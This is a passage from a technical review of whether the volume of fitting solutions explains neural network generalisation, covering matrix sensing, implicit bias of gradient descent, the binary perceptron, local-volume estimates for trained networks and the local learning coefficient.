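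where the a's are the weights in W_2 and the b's those in W_1. As with the outputs of other very wide random networks, such a sum follows a bell curve. Two entries in the same row share their a's but have different b's, and since the b's are independent and average zero, the two entries are uncorrelated. For Gaussian variables, that makes them independent. A very wide product is therefore just a table of 25 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. Such a distribution looks the same from every direction, so its components along the ten free directions are independent of those along the 15 measured ones.

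In the 5 × 5 case, with the Gaussian prior of the main experiments, each entry of a very wide product has a variance of 1/5. The squares of the target's entries add up to one, so the target contributes an average of 1/25, or 0.04, in each direction. The table gives the expected squared errors for random measurements and an exact fit.

| Matrix | Error in an unmeasured direction | Error on a new random measurement |
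|---|---|---|
| Random draw that ignores the data | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Random draw that fits, very wide product | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| Correct in measured directions, zero elsewhere | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| The target | 0 | 0 |

The data help the random fit predict an ordinary new measurement, but only through the part that overlaps with old measurements. In the unmeasured directions, its error is six times the error from setting the matrix to zero there. A prior with smaller weights would reduce this error from 0.24 towards 0.04, but not below it, because the unmeasured part of the matrix would still be unrelated to the target.

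For Gaussian priors, Alexander and colleagues also show how fast the advantage of fitting disappears. It is at most

(2c/√k) / (p − c/√k),

where p is the probability that a table of independent Gaussian numbers fits the measurements, and c is a constant that they don't calculate. For large k, quadrupling the width halves the bound. But p is very small. If the 15 measurements were orthogonal to each other, it would be about one in a million at the threshold of 0.02 that the experiments used. The bound would then mean nothing until √k was over a million times c. We therefore need experiments to find out what happens at realistic widths.

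Alexander and colleagues point out that the theorem keeps the threshold ε fixed as the width grows, so a small enough ε at each width might still make Guess and Check generalise. They rule this out in one special case, with a square matrix, depth two, no activation, a Gaussian prior and a target whose entries are all zero.

### Gradient descent from small weights

Gradient descent can recover the target under similar conditions. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, proved this for products of depth two with no activation. Their theorem requires the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix M:

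(1 − ρ)‖M‖² ≤ Σ⟨A_i, M⟩² ≤ (1 + ρ)‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and ρ is less than one. Two different matrices of low enough rank can't then give the same measurements, because their difference would also have low rank and would have to measure zero.

Under this condition, gradient descent from very small random weights reaches a low generalisation loss with a probability that approaches one as the width k grows. Together with the width theorem, this result gives what Alexander and colleagues call the "first canonical case" in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent. The proof requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5), which is a factor of 10⁻²⁷ at width 100, but the experiments succeeded with much larger starting weights.

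Gradient descent can learn about unmeasured directions because W is a product. Let G be the direction in which W itself would have to move to reduce the training loss fastest. G is a combination of the measurement matrices, so moving W along it would never change the unmeasured part. But gradient descent changes the factors. At depth two, a small step of size η changes W by approximately

η(W_2W_2ᵀG + GW_1ᵀW_1),

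where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Multiplying G by the current weights can turn it towards unmeasured directions.

When the weights are tiny, each rank-one pattern in G makes the matching part of W grow in proportion to its current size. This growth is exponential, so the part matching the strongest pattern becomes much larger than the others. Suppose two parts start at a size of 10⁻⁶, and the first has twice the exponential growth rate of the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 10⁻³. If both had started at 10⁻¹², the second would have only reached 10⁻⁶. The smaller the starting weights, the closer W stays to rank one while the strongest part grows.

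This no longer holds if training starts from weights of ordinary size. In a very wide product, W_2W_2ᵀ and W_1ᵀW_1 are then almost multiples of the identity matrix and hardly change during training. Each step therefore moves W almost exactly along G, and the unmeasured part keeps its random starting value, so gradient descent would have the same expected loss as a random fit, 0.24. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) likewise associates large starting weights with nearly linear training and poor generalisation. As in Peleg and Hein's experiments, the advantage comes from combining gradient descent with suitable starting weights.

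Researchers knew about this bias before they could explain it. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) observed that gradient descent from near-zero weights tended to reach solutions with a low nuclear norm, although many other matrices also fitted the data perfectly. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. A low nuclear norm tends to go with low rank. They argued that gradient descent would find the solution with the lowest nuclear norm if the starting weights and step size were small enough. According to *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (Wu and Rebeschini, 2021), later proofs confirmed this in special cases, including one where multiplying the measurement matrices in any order gives the same result.

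However, the nuclear norm may be the wrong description of the bias. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora et al., 2019) found settings where training a product of matrices recovered the target more accurately than minimising the nuclear norm did. Arora and colleagues suspected that no simple norm captures the bias and that explaining it requires analysing the path of training. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) linked the bias to greedy learning, in which the rank increases only as needed, and stressed the importance of small starting weights.

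### Why deep products are nearly rank one

The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues keeps the width fixed and increases the depth. It assumes no activation, a rank-one target of length one, and measurements that have the restricted isometry property for rank-two matrices. The prior is Gaussian, but the weights are then rescaled so that W also has length one. Under these conditions, a random solution that fits the measurements has a generalisation loss below a constant multiple of ε, except with a probability of order 1/d.

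The proof has four main steps:

1. Every random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences build up as we multiply more matrices. For 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, the ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values of the product typically grows by about 15% with each factor. It is about 4 after ten factors and about 1,100 after 50. A matrix that stretches only one direction has rank one, so a deep product is nearly rank one.
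2. The first or last matrix can spoil this by almost cancelling the dominant direction. The chance of a severe enough cancellation is of order 1/d. This accounts for the rate in the theorem, because the chance of failing in any other way shrinks much faster with depth.
3. After rescaling, the product is equally likely to land near any rank-one matrix of length one. Its chance of landing near the target, and so of fitting the data, does not shrink as the depth grows.
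4. If W is nearly rank one, its difference from the target is nearly rank two. By the restricted isometry property, a small error on the measurements then means a small error overall.

Bad fits therefore become rarer with depth while fits in general do not, so most fits are good once the network is deep enough. As with width, the guarantee may start only at extreme values, because the failure probability has to be small compared with the chance of fitting at all, which may itself be tiny.

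Both theorems depend on how deep the product is compared with its width, which is why they seem to conflict. Adding factors at a fixed width brings the product closer to rank one, because the typical ratio between its top two singular values grows. That ratio reaches 100 after about 33 factors at width 5, but it takes about 4,600 at width 500, where it grows by only about 0.1% per factor. Widening a network of fixed depth therefore moves it away from the rank-one regime.

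Depth helps here because the target has rank one. A very deep product has a strong architectural bias towards such matrices, since its prior puts nearly all its volume close to rank one. The rescaling also gives every draw the correct length, which would otherwise have to be determined from the data. The theorem does not guarantee the same benefit for a target with several strong patterns, which this prior would rarely produce.

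### What happened in experiments

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices with no activation, with tanh, and with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that random draws almost never fitted the data.

| Setting | Width experiments | Depth experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 2 to 10 |
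| Width | Varied | 5 |
| Random draws per trial | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Training-loss threshold | 0.02 | 0.0035 |
| Rescaling to length one | No | Yes |

Each trial used a new rank-one target and 15 new random measurements. Alexander and colleagues averaged the generalisation loss over all the draws that fitted, and report the median of eight trials. As the width increased, Guess and Check got worse until it did no better than a single draw that wasn't checked against the data. Gradient descent from small weights did well at every width, though less well with Leaky ReLU than with the other two activations.

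Guess and Check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent by depth ten. At that depth, the typical ratio between the top two singular values is only about 4, so the benefit appears well before a typical product is close to rank one. The experiments stopped there because gradients in deeper products became so small that gradient descent took too long.

These depth experiments don't meet the theorem's strict conditions. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank two has 16 degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can't preserve the size of every such matrix. The 15 measurements still identify most rank-one targets, because no other rank-one matrix gives the same values.

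Both trends also held for uniform priors, for matrix completion, for gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of each step into the next), and for targets of rank two with 22 measurements. In another experiment, Guess and Check improved with depth even without the rescaling. This partly addresses the concern that the two theorems use different priors, but the evidence is only experimental.

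With rank-two targets, gradient descent became less accurate at large depths. It found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target, and 22 measurements were too few to rule them out. A bias towards low rank can therefore be too strong, even when the target has low rank.

### Depth with a single output

Low rank is useful in matrix sensing because it links the rows of the matrix, so measuring some entries tells us about others. The matrix of a network with one output has only one row, so depth helps random sampling much less. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives the exact distribution of randomly sampled solutions that fit the data for such networks, with Gaussian weights and no activation function.

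The network computes θ·x, where the vector θ is the product of its weight matrices. If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, we can split θ into a part within the span of the training inputs and a part orthogonal to them. The data determine the first part completely. Hanin and Zlokapa show that the second part points in a uniformly random direction, whatever the depth and width, so only its length can depend on the data.

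Without hidden layers, even the length is independent of the data. Hidden layers give all the components of θ a shared random scale, so the size of the part that fits the data provides information about the size of the rest. For networks that are much wider than both their depth and the number of examples, the strength of this effect depends on a single number, the effective depth:

(hidden layers × training examples) / width.

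As this number grows, the squared length of the second part approaches the value it would have if the target were spread evenly over all directions. For example, if there are 60 training examples in 100 dimensions and the first part has a squared length of 0.6, the second part has a squared length of about 0.4.

Hanin and Zlokapa call this optimal extrapolation, because it corresponds to the prior that makes the training data most probable. But a single random solution performs poorly outside the span. If the target's unseen part also has a squared length of 0.4, the expected squared error there is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because the solution's unseen part is unrelated in direction to the target's. Setting the solution's unseen part to zero would halve that error. Alexander and colleagues list this work among the results in favour of Guess and Check, but the sampled network learns only a scale in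 the directions that the data don't determine.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

Alexander and colleagues connect their model to ordinary networks by showing that each column of W is the output of a fully connected network with the same weights. The first column is its output for the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second for (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. In the wide limit of a network without activations, the correlation between two outputs equals the cosine of the angle between their inputs. The inputs here are orthogonal, so the correlation is zero and knowing one output doesn't help predict another.

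Natural inputs are rarely orthogonal. Two images of the same digit, for instance, share many bright pixels. If the outputs for two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, knowing one removes 25% of the variance in the other, and at 0.9 it removes 81%. Fitting many images can therefore strongly constrain a random network's output on a new one, even at infinite width. Mingard and colleagues modelled random networks in this limit with a Gaussian process, which classified digits accurately. The width theorem shows that sampling can fail completely, but not that it fails on data like this. The image networks that Peleg and Hein sampled did about equally well at every width.

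The theorem also requires an antisymmetric activation, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. Tanh has this property but ReLU doesn't. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they have a positive average, which makes the network's outputs correlated even for orthogonal inputs. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no bias terms, this correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, for orthogonal inputs of equal length. The output for one input therefore gives some information about the output for the other, although that information need not suit the target.

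A rank-one matrix is also the simplest case of a narrow teacher, since a network with one hidden unit can compute it. The width theorem is consistent with the guarantee for narrow teachers, because that guarantee assumes a prior over a finite set of weight values and requires far more examples than a 5 × 5 matrix can provide.

The depth theorem is harder to transfer to image networks. It applies only to rank-one targets and networks without activation functions, and Peleg and Hein found that extra depth made sampled image networks worse. In the theorem's setting, depth favours nearly rank-one matrices, which suit a rank-one target, but the functions it favours in image networks may not suit classification as well.

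## The binary perceptron: training finds rare solutions, not typical ones

The binary perceptron is even simpler than a matrix product, and physicists have studied the volume of its solutions since the 1980s. In this model, researchers can directly compare the solutions that fill most of the volume with those that algorithms find.

A perceptron is a linear classifier whose output is the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. In the binary version, each of the N weights is +1 or −1.

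### The Gardner volume

In 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner showed how to calculate the share of a perceptron's weight space that fits P random examples. With binary weights, the calculation amounts to counting the settings that fit,

Z = Σ_W Π_μ Θ(y_μ × W·x_μ),

where x_μ is the input of example μ, y_μ is its label (+1 or −1), and Θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. A setting W adds 1 to the count if it gets every example right and 0 if it gets any wrong. Under a uniform prior, the volume of fitting solutions, P(F), is Z/2^N.

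Suppose each label is set by a coin toss, so there is nothing to generalise and we can only ask how many examples the weights can store. Each example rules out half of the settings on average, so the average of Z over all datasets is 2^(N−P). With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, this average is 2¹⁰⁰, but almost all datasets have no solution. The average is large only because a tiny fraction of datasets have enormous numbers of solutions.

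Gardner therefore averaged log Z, which describes the datasets one is likely to meet. The calculation uses the identity

average of log Z = limit, as n → 0, of (1/n) × log(average of Zⁿ).

When n is a positive whole number, Zⁿ counts the ways n copies of the network can all fit the data, and its average is easier to calculate. Physicists then extend the formula for that average down to n = 0, which is not a rigorous step. They call this the replica method.

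Krauth and Mézard applied the method to binary weights in 1989 and predicted a limit of about 0.833 random examples per weight, compared with two for continuous weights. Mathematicians took more than three decades to prove the limit for binary weights, as Gong and Li (2026) recount in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*.

### Typical solutions are isolated

We can study what surrounds a typical solution by using a second perceptron with random binary weights, the teacher, to label the data. Every setting of the weights was equally likely to be the teacher's, so every setting that fits the data is still equally likely. The teacher is therefore a typical solution, and we can examine its neighbours.

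Suppose the teacher has 10,001 weights and labels 5,000 inputs, each a random list of +1s and −1s. Flipping one weight changes an input's label only if the other 10,000 terms in the sum cancel exactly, which happens about 0.8% of the time. One flip therefore changes about 40 of the 5,000 labels on average. The probability that a given flip changes none of them is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so almost certainly all 10,001 possible flips change at least one label.

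Flipping k weights at once gives many more combinations, but the probability that each label changes grows like √(k/N). While k/N is small, the chance of keeping every label falls faster than the number of combinations grows. In this example, the nearest other solution is usually about 20 flips away, or 0.2% of the weights. This distance grows in proportion to N, so in a large network, flipping a few weights does not lead from one typical solution to another.

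Huang, Wong and Kabashima had predicted this isolation for random labels in 2013, and a year later Huang and Kabashima argued that it makes binary perceptrons hard to train. In many other problems with random constraints, known algorithms fail once the solutions are isolated.

### Algorithms find dense clusters

Yet several algorithms solve the problem in time that grows almost in proportion to N. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four that can store between 0.69 and 0.75 random examples per weight. One repeatedly estimates how often each weight is +1 among the solutions and nudges each weight towards its estimate until all the weights settle. Another shows the network one example at a time and stores only a small whole number for each weight.

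Baldassi and colleagues started walks from solutions that such algorithms had found, flipping one weight at a time and accepting only flips that kept every example correctly classified. A typical solution would have allowed no such flips. These walks covered distances proportional to N, through a number of solutions that grew exponentially with N.

To find out where such solutions come from, they defined the local entropy of a solution W,

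S(W, d) = (1/N) × log(number of solutions that differ from W in a share d of the weights),

and repeated the replica calculation with extra weight on solutions with many neighbours. At every load below 0.833, they found clusters so dense that, on this logarithmic scale, almost every setting near the centre is a solution. The standard calculation had missed them because they hold an exponentially small share of all solutions. Up to a load of about 0.77, the dense centres seem to belong to one huge connected structure. Beyond that it appears to break up, which would explain why the best algorithms stop at about 0.75.

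### Proofs of isolation and of the clusters

The first proofs concerned a symmetric version of the model, which *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) studied as an easier case. A setting of the weights stores an input if the weighted sum is close enough to zero on either side, so reversing every weight turns one solution into another. The number of solutions for a typical dataset is close to the average over all datasets, so a calculation like the one for the teacher's neighbours also works for typical solutions. Perkins and Xu (2021) used this in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* to prove that typical solutions are isolated at every load below the storage limit, assuming that a certain curve has the shape seen in plots.

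Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved in *Binary perceptron* that the clusters also exist, provided there are few enough examples per weight. In the symmetric version, one cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight, and one can be turned into the other by flipping one weight at a time, with a solution at every step. In the original version, two solutions connected in this way can differ in any chosen share of the weights below 100%, though a larger share may require fewer examples per weight.

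Their proof includes an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to N². It sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in small blocks. Within each block, it chooses each weight by a majority vote among the examples that most need correcting.

In October 2026, Gong and Li gave the first proof that typical solutions are isolated in the original version with random labels. The earlier argument fails for this version because the average number of solutions is exponentially larger than the likely number. Gong and Li instead made the number of examples random and used the fact that an extra example can only remove solutions. They proved that, at every load where solutions exist, at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions are not isolated, where c is a positive constant.

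Gong and Li also combined their theorem with an earlier one about stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the inputs change slightly. Together, the theorems show that with Gaussian inputs, any stable algorithm that reliably finds solutions almost always finds one that is not isolated. Intuitively, an isolated solution stops working when the inputs change slightly, and the nearest other solution is too far away for a stable algorithm to reach.

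Claim (c) therefore fails. As N grows, the isolated solutions' share of the solution volume approaches 1, but the probability that a stable algorithm ends at one of them approaches 0. The weaker claim that training selects between basins by volume also fails, because the algorithms end up in clusters whose share of the volume vanishes.

### How well each kind generalises

With a teacher, we can ask which kind of solution does better on new inputs. If a student and the teacher agree on a share s of their weights, their overlap is R = 2s − 1, and they disagree on a new random input with probability

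(1/π) × arccos R.

In a large network, any two typical solutions have almost the same overlap q, and a typical solution has this same overlap with the teacher. The average of very many typical solutions is closer to the teacher than a single one is. Its squared length is qN and its dot product with the teacher's weights is also qN, so the cosine of the angle between them is q/√q = √q. Solving the standard replica equations for q gives the following error rates.

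| Examples per weight | Typical solution | Average of all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 23% |
| Just below 1.245 | 26% | 19% |
| Above 1.245 | 0% | 0% |

Baldassi and colleagues plotted the error of a typical solution and the error of the average of all solutions. Solutions at the centres of dense clusters had errors between the two, as did those found by one of the fast algorithms. With 0.5 examples per weight, training therefore beats a typical solution, but by less than nine percentage points. The average does better still, but its weights are not binary, so it is not a possible setting of the network.

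At 1.245 examples per weight, every solution but the teacher disappears, and the error of a typical solution drops suddenly to zero. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares this jump to a phase transition in a solid. The elimination formula, which averages volumes over all datasets, puts the jump at about 1.45 because, as with storage, rare datasets with many solutions inflate the average.

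Claim (a) fails by the comparative standard below 1.245 examples per weight and holds perfectly above it. But the fast algorithms work poorly between about 1 and 1.5 examples per weight, so just above 1.245 they still have trouble finding the fitting volume, even though all of it generalises perfectly.

### How a tiny share of the volume can matter

Suppose a network with 10,000 weights has 2³⁰⁰⁰ isolated solutions and 2²⁰⁰⁰ in a dense cluster. A random draw from the solutions has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, of landing in the cluster. The odds are different for a search that changes a few weights at a time. In the example with 5,000 labels, a setting one flip away from an isolated solution makes about 40 errors, so the training error gives little sign that a solution is near. Around a cluster, the error falls gradually towards a region where many steps lead to solutions.

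As in the ten-weight example, claim (b) holds here while claim (a) fails, because the isolated solutions are so numerous.

### More weights than the teacher

A supporter of the volume hypothesis could object that these students have no more weights than their teacher. Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues gave the student many more weights than the teacher in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (2021). The teacher labelled inputs with D components, and the student received N binary features, each the sign of a random combination of those components. Training changed only the N binary weights on these features.

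As the number of weights grows, solutions appear first, and large dense regions of them appear later. In one case, with twice as many examples as input components, solutions first exist at about 957 weights for every 1,000 examples, and large dense regions appear only at about 1,104. In large networks, none of the tested algorithms found solutions between these two thresholds.

Adding weights enlarged the dense regions, but isolated solutions with poor generalisation remained by far the most common. The experiments included simulated annealing, which is meant to sample solutions in proportion to their volume. It flips weights at random and gradually accepts fewer flips that add errors. With 20 weights per example, in networks small enough for it to succeed, its solutions had the error rate that the theory predicts for typical ones. Three other methods, including a version of SGD for binary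 weights, did much better. Pakman and colleagues' binary image networks showed the same kind of gap.

The result depends on counting every setting that classifies the training data correctly. Abbe and colleagues proved that if we require a larger margin, so that the weighted sums must clear the boundary by more than the basic condition requires, almost all qualifying settings lie in wide clusters. These settings are exponentially rare among all solutions, and a random draw from them would not look like a typical solution. This may help explain why typical networks did better in the density-of-states experiments that required a low training loss.

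### Continuous weights and deeper networks

Isolation seems to come from discrete weights. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) also found isolated solutions and dense clusters when weights could take several values instead of two. With continuous weights, the solutions of an ordinary perceptron form a single connected region. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) made the problem harder by also accepting weights that put training examples slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, but typical solutions still always had others close by.

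With continuous weights, wide, flat regions were still exponentially rare, and algorithms still tended to end up in them. Students that reached these regions also made fewer errors on new inputs. Unlike with binary weights, algorithms kept finding solutions after the wide regions had broken up, apparently right up to the storage limit, so training may not depend on these regions.

The evidence from image networks is less direct. In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues trained multilayer networks with binary weights on MNIST and reached a test error of 1.25% with about ten million weights. When they started a random walk from a trained solution and accepted only weight settings that still fit all the training images, the test error rose and the solutions around the walk became sparser. We would expect this if training had found an unusually good region and the walk was drifting towards more typical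 solutions.

The 2021 study also trained convolutional networks with continuous weights on CIFAR-10. SGD and Adam found flat solutions, and different starting weights led to different solutions. Baldassi and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, but they did not randomly sample solutions that fit the training data, so these experiments don't show whether the flat solutions are rare.

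Local entropy has also led to new training methods. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, replace the loss L(w) with

−(1/β) × log ∫ exp(−βL(w′) − βγ|w′ − w|²/2) dw′,

which is low when many settings w′ near w have a low loss. The constant β sets how strongly low losses count, and γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The integral is too hard to calculate for a deep network, so one of their two methods trains several copies of the network at once and pulls them towards their average. The pull grows during training, until the copies meet in a single wide valley. Both methods found flatter solutions than ordinary SGD and improved test error on standard image networks. They seek a large volume around a single solution, which in the binary perceptron leads away from the region where most of the total volume lies.

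## Estimates for networks too large to sample

Language models have too many weights for Guess and Check or for the walks that measure the density of states. But researchers can start from one trained network and estimate how likely a random draw from the prior is to behave like it. This estimate covers a single solution, so it is only indirect evidence about claim (a).

### The chance of drawing a trained network

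Scherlis and Belrose call the trained network the anchor. They choose a cost that measures how differently another network behaves from the anchor, and a threshold ε for that cost. The anchor's neighbourhood contains every weight setting for which the cost stays below ε along the straight line from the anchor. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from a prior, usually the Gaussian used to initialise training, fall in this neighbourhood.

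Their main cost function is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predictions, averaged over a set of inputs. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the anchor gives one of two classes a probability of 90% and another network gives it 85%, the divergence is about 0.01, the threshold in most of their experiments. A KL neighbourhood contains only networks that act like the anchor, whereas a low-loss region can include networks that disagree on new inputs. The neighbourhood's volume therefore measures something close to P(f), the probability that random weights compute a particular function.

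One of their anchors was Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that a random draw of weights would land in its neighbourhood about once in 10^360,000,000 tries.

### Finding the long directions

Earlier estimates, which averaged rⁿ over random directions, were too low because most of the volume lies along a few directions in which the region extends very far. Suppose the logarithms of the estimates from single directions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The true volume is then e^(σ²/2) times the typical estimate, and most of it comes from directions about σ standard deviations above the mean. If σ is 10, the typical estimate is too small by a factor of 5 × 10²¹, and random sampling finds a direction that would correct it about once in 10²³ draws. In practice, the estimates varied over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so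 σ was far larger than 10.

The estimator's errors are nearly always underestimates. Because it is never negative and is right on average, the chance that it overestimates the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 10^−m. So when two such estimators disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate. This let Scherlis and Belrose compare methods without knowing the true volume.

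Their improvement is to sample the long directions more often. They draw a random direction u, multiply it by a matrix P to get v = Pu, and measure the radius r along v. For ordinary volume, they then replace rⁿ with

rⁿ / |v|ⁿ,

where n is the number of weights and |v| is the length of v. If P has a determinant of one, this correction keeps the estimator right on average.

The stretched ball from earlier, with half-widths of 1 and 100, has the same volume as a round ball of radius 10. If P divides the short directions by 10 and multiplies the long ones by 10, the radius along v is exactly 10 × |v|, so every sample gives the correct volume.

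For a real network, Scherlis and Belrose have to guess which directions are long. They use the running average of the squared gradient that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each weight. A small average suggests that the weight has little effect on the loss, so they stretch their samples along that weight's direction. With a Gaussian prior, they also replace rⁿ with an integral of the prior's density along the line from the anchor.

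They compared several choices of P on a network with 4,810 weights that recognised handwritten digits. Adam's averages gave much larger estimates than uniform sampling. The full matrix of second derivatives gave almost no improvement, although its diagonal alone worked well. They found this surprising, and suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighbourhood.

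### Poisoned networks and training checkpoints

Using Adam's averages also raised the estimates for Pythia and for ConvNeXt, the image network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without poison. The improved estimates were several standard deviations above most of the simple samples, so taking more simple samples would probably not have closed the gap.

The poisoned ConvNeXt ended with a smaller local volume than the ordinary one under both methods. The difference remained when KL divergence was measured only on the correctly labelled training images, whose labels both networks fit, so one could detect it without having the poisoned examples.

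For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on the poison set and on the validation set diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first slowed learning in general and only later caused overfitting. For Pythia, the local volume fell rapidly at the start of training and then more smoothly.

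Local volume therefore can't serve as a simple score for generalisation. A network that has learned little can have a large neighbourhood, and useful learning can shrink it. Fan and colleagues also found that basins shrank as they added training data. The comparison between poisoned and ordinary networks is more informative because both fit the same clean training images.

### Why a rare network has a long description

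Suppose that a sender and a receiver share a long list of random draws from the prior. The sender can describe the anchor's behaviour by giving the position of the first draw that lands in its neighbourhood. If the local volume is P, this position is typically around 1/P, and writing it down takes about

log₂(1/P) = −log₂ P

bits. Halving the volume adds one bit.

A sender could transmit the labels of a training set by describing a network and then listing the corrections to its predictions. The principle of minimum description length favours the network that makes the whole message shortest. The poisoned and ordinary networks need similar corrections on clean training images, but the poisoned one takes more bits to describe. This is a reason to expect it to generalise worse, provided that the prior suits the task.

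For Pythia, the estimated description length is about 1.2 billion bits. This is longer than the shortest possible description, since storing the network's 31 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take about 1.0 billion bits. The true volume may be much larger than estimated, or training may have moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution.

The estimates are also too small to explain generalisation through the guarantees for typical networks. A PAC-Bayes bound for networks in the neighbourhood would limit the gap between training and test error only if log(1/P) were small compared with the number of training examples. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, P would have to be well above 10^−22,000, but the estimates for the image network are millions of orders of magnitude smaller. A neighbourhood that included every network with low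 loss could be much larger.

### What the improved estimates leave out

Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. Each estimate almost equals the largest single sample, which suggests that the samples have missed the longest directions. The choice of P could also suit one anchor better than another and distort a comparison, so they also report the simple estimates. They propose checking the results with a slower method based on gradient descent with added noise.

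The neighbourhood also leaves out networks elsewhere in weight space that behave the same way. For example, the 1,000 units in a hidden layer can be arranged in about 10^2,568 orders without changing the network's function. Counting those copies would make little difference to a probability with 360 million zeros after the decimal point, but there may be many other copies that such symmetries don't produce.

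Even an exact local volume would not settle claim (c). For two sets of low-loss solutions, A and B, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in one rather than the other as

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [D(A) / D(B)],

where P(A) is the volume of A and D(A) is the average factor by which training makes settings in A more likely than they are under the prior. The strongest form of (c) requires the second ratio to be one when the losses are equal. A weaker form requires only that the first ratio matters more.

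The binary perceptron fails even the weaker test, because its search algorithms end in dense clusters that hold a vanishing share of the volume. For the image network, the local volumes of one good and one poisoned solution don't give either ratio, because A should include every good solution and B every bad one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would directly estimate the chance that training produces it.

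### How volume changes as the loss threshold falls

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to a small region around one solution. Let V(ε) be the volume in that region where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The loss here is the average over all possible data, not just the training set. For small ε,

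V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a positive whole number, and λ is the local learning coefficient. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a setting that meets the new threshold takes λ more bits.

For a network with N weights, λ is at most N/2. Near a minimum, a smooth loss rises no faster than some quadratic function, so it stays below ε throughout a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. The volume of that ball is proportional to ε^(N/2). If the loss is flatter in some directions, the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, and λ is smaller.

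For two weights, x and y, with loss x² + y², the settings whose loss is below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, the maximum for two weights.

For the loss x²y², the condition is |xy| < √ε. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross that follows both axes. To keep its area finite, we limit both weights to between −1 and 1. In the quarter where both are positive, y can take any value up to 1 while x is below √ε, and after that it can go up to √ε/x. The area of all four quarters is therefore

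4 × [√ε + ∫ (√ε/x) dx] = 4√ε × [1 + ½ log(1/ε)],

where the integral runs from √ε to 1. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) includes the same logarithmic factor in its definition of λ for the whole weight space.

| Threshold ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 714 |
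| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | About 10,000 |

Scherlis and Belrose found that their local volumes shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as if every direction were quadratic. They suggest this may be because they used KL divergence instead of loss, or because the Gaussian prior limits the volume of flat directions. The sampling could also explain it. If steep, quadratic directions limit the radius of almost every sample, that radius is proportional to √ε, and the estimated volume shrinks as ε^(N/2) even if the network has many flatter directions.

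### What λ predicts about training

The formula matters for claim (c) because it shows where a Bayesian posterior concentrates. With n training examples, the posterior probability of a region around a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the training loss at the solution. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the smaller λ eventually dominates, even if it started with much less volume. Suppose that it starts with a disadvantage of 10²⁰ but its λ is smaller by 5. Its relative share then grows as n⁵, and the two regions are level at n = 10,000.

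Lau and colleagues estimate λ by running gradient descent with added noise, together with a pull back towards the solution. They compare the average training loss along this run with the loss at the solution:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution).

They tested this on networks without activation functions, for which theorists had calculated the true λ, and the estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true value for ordinary image networks, so they compared only the estimates for similar networks.

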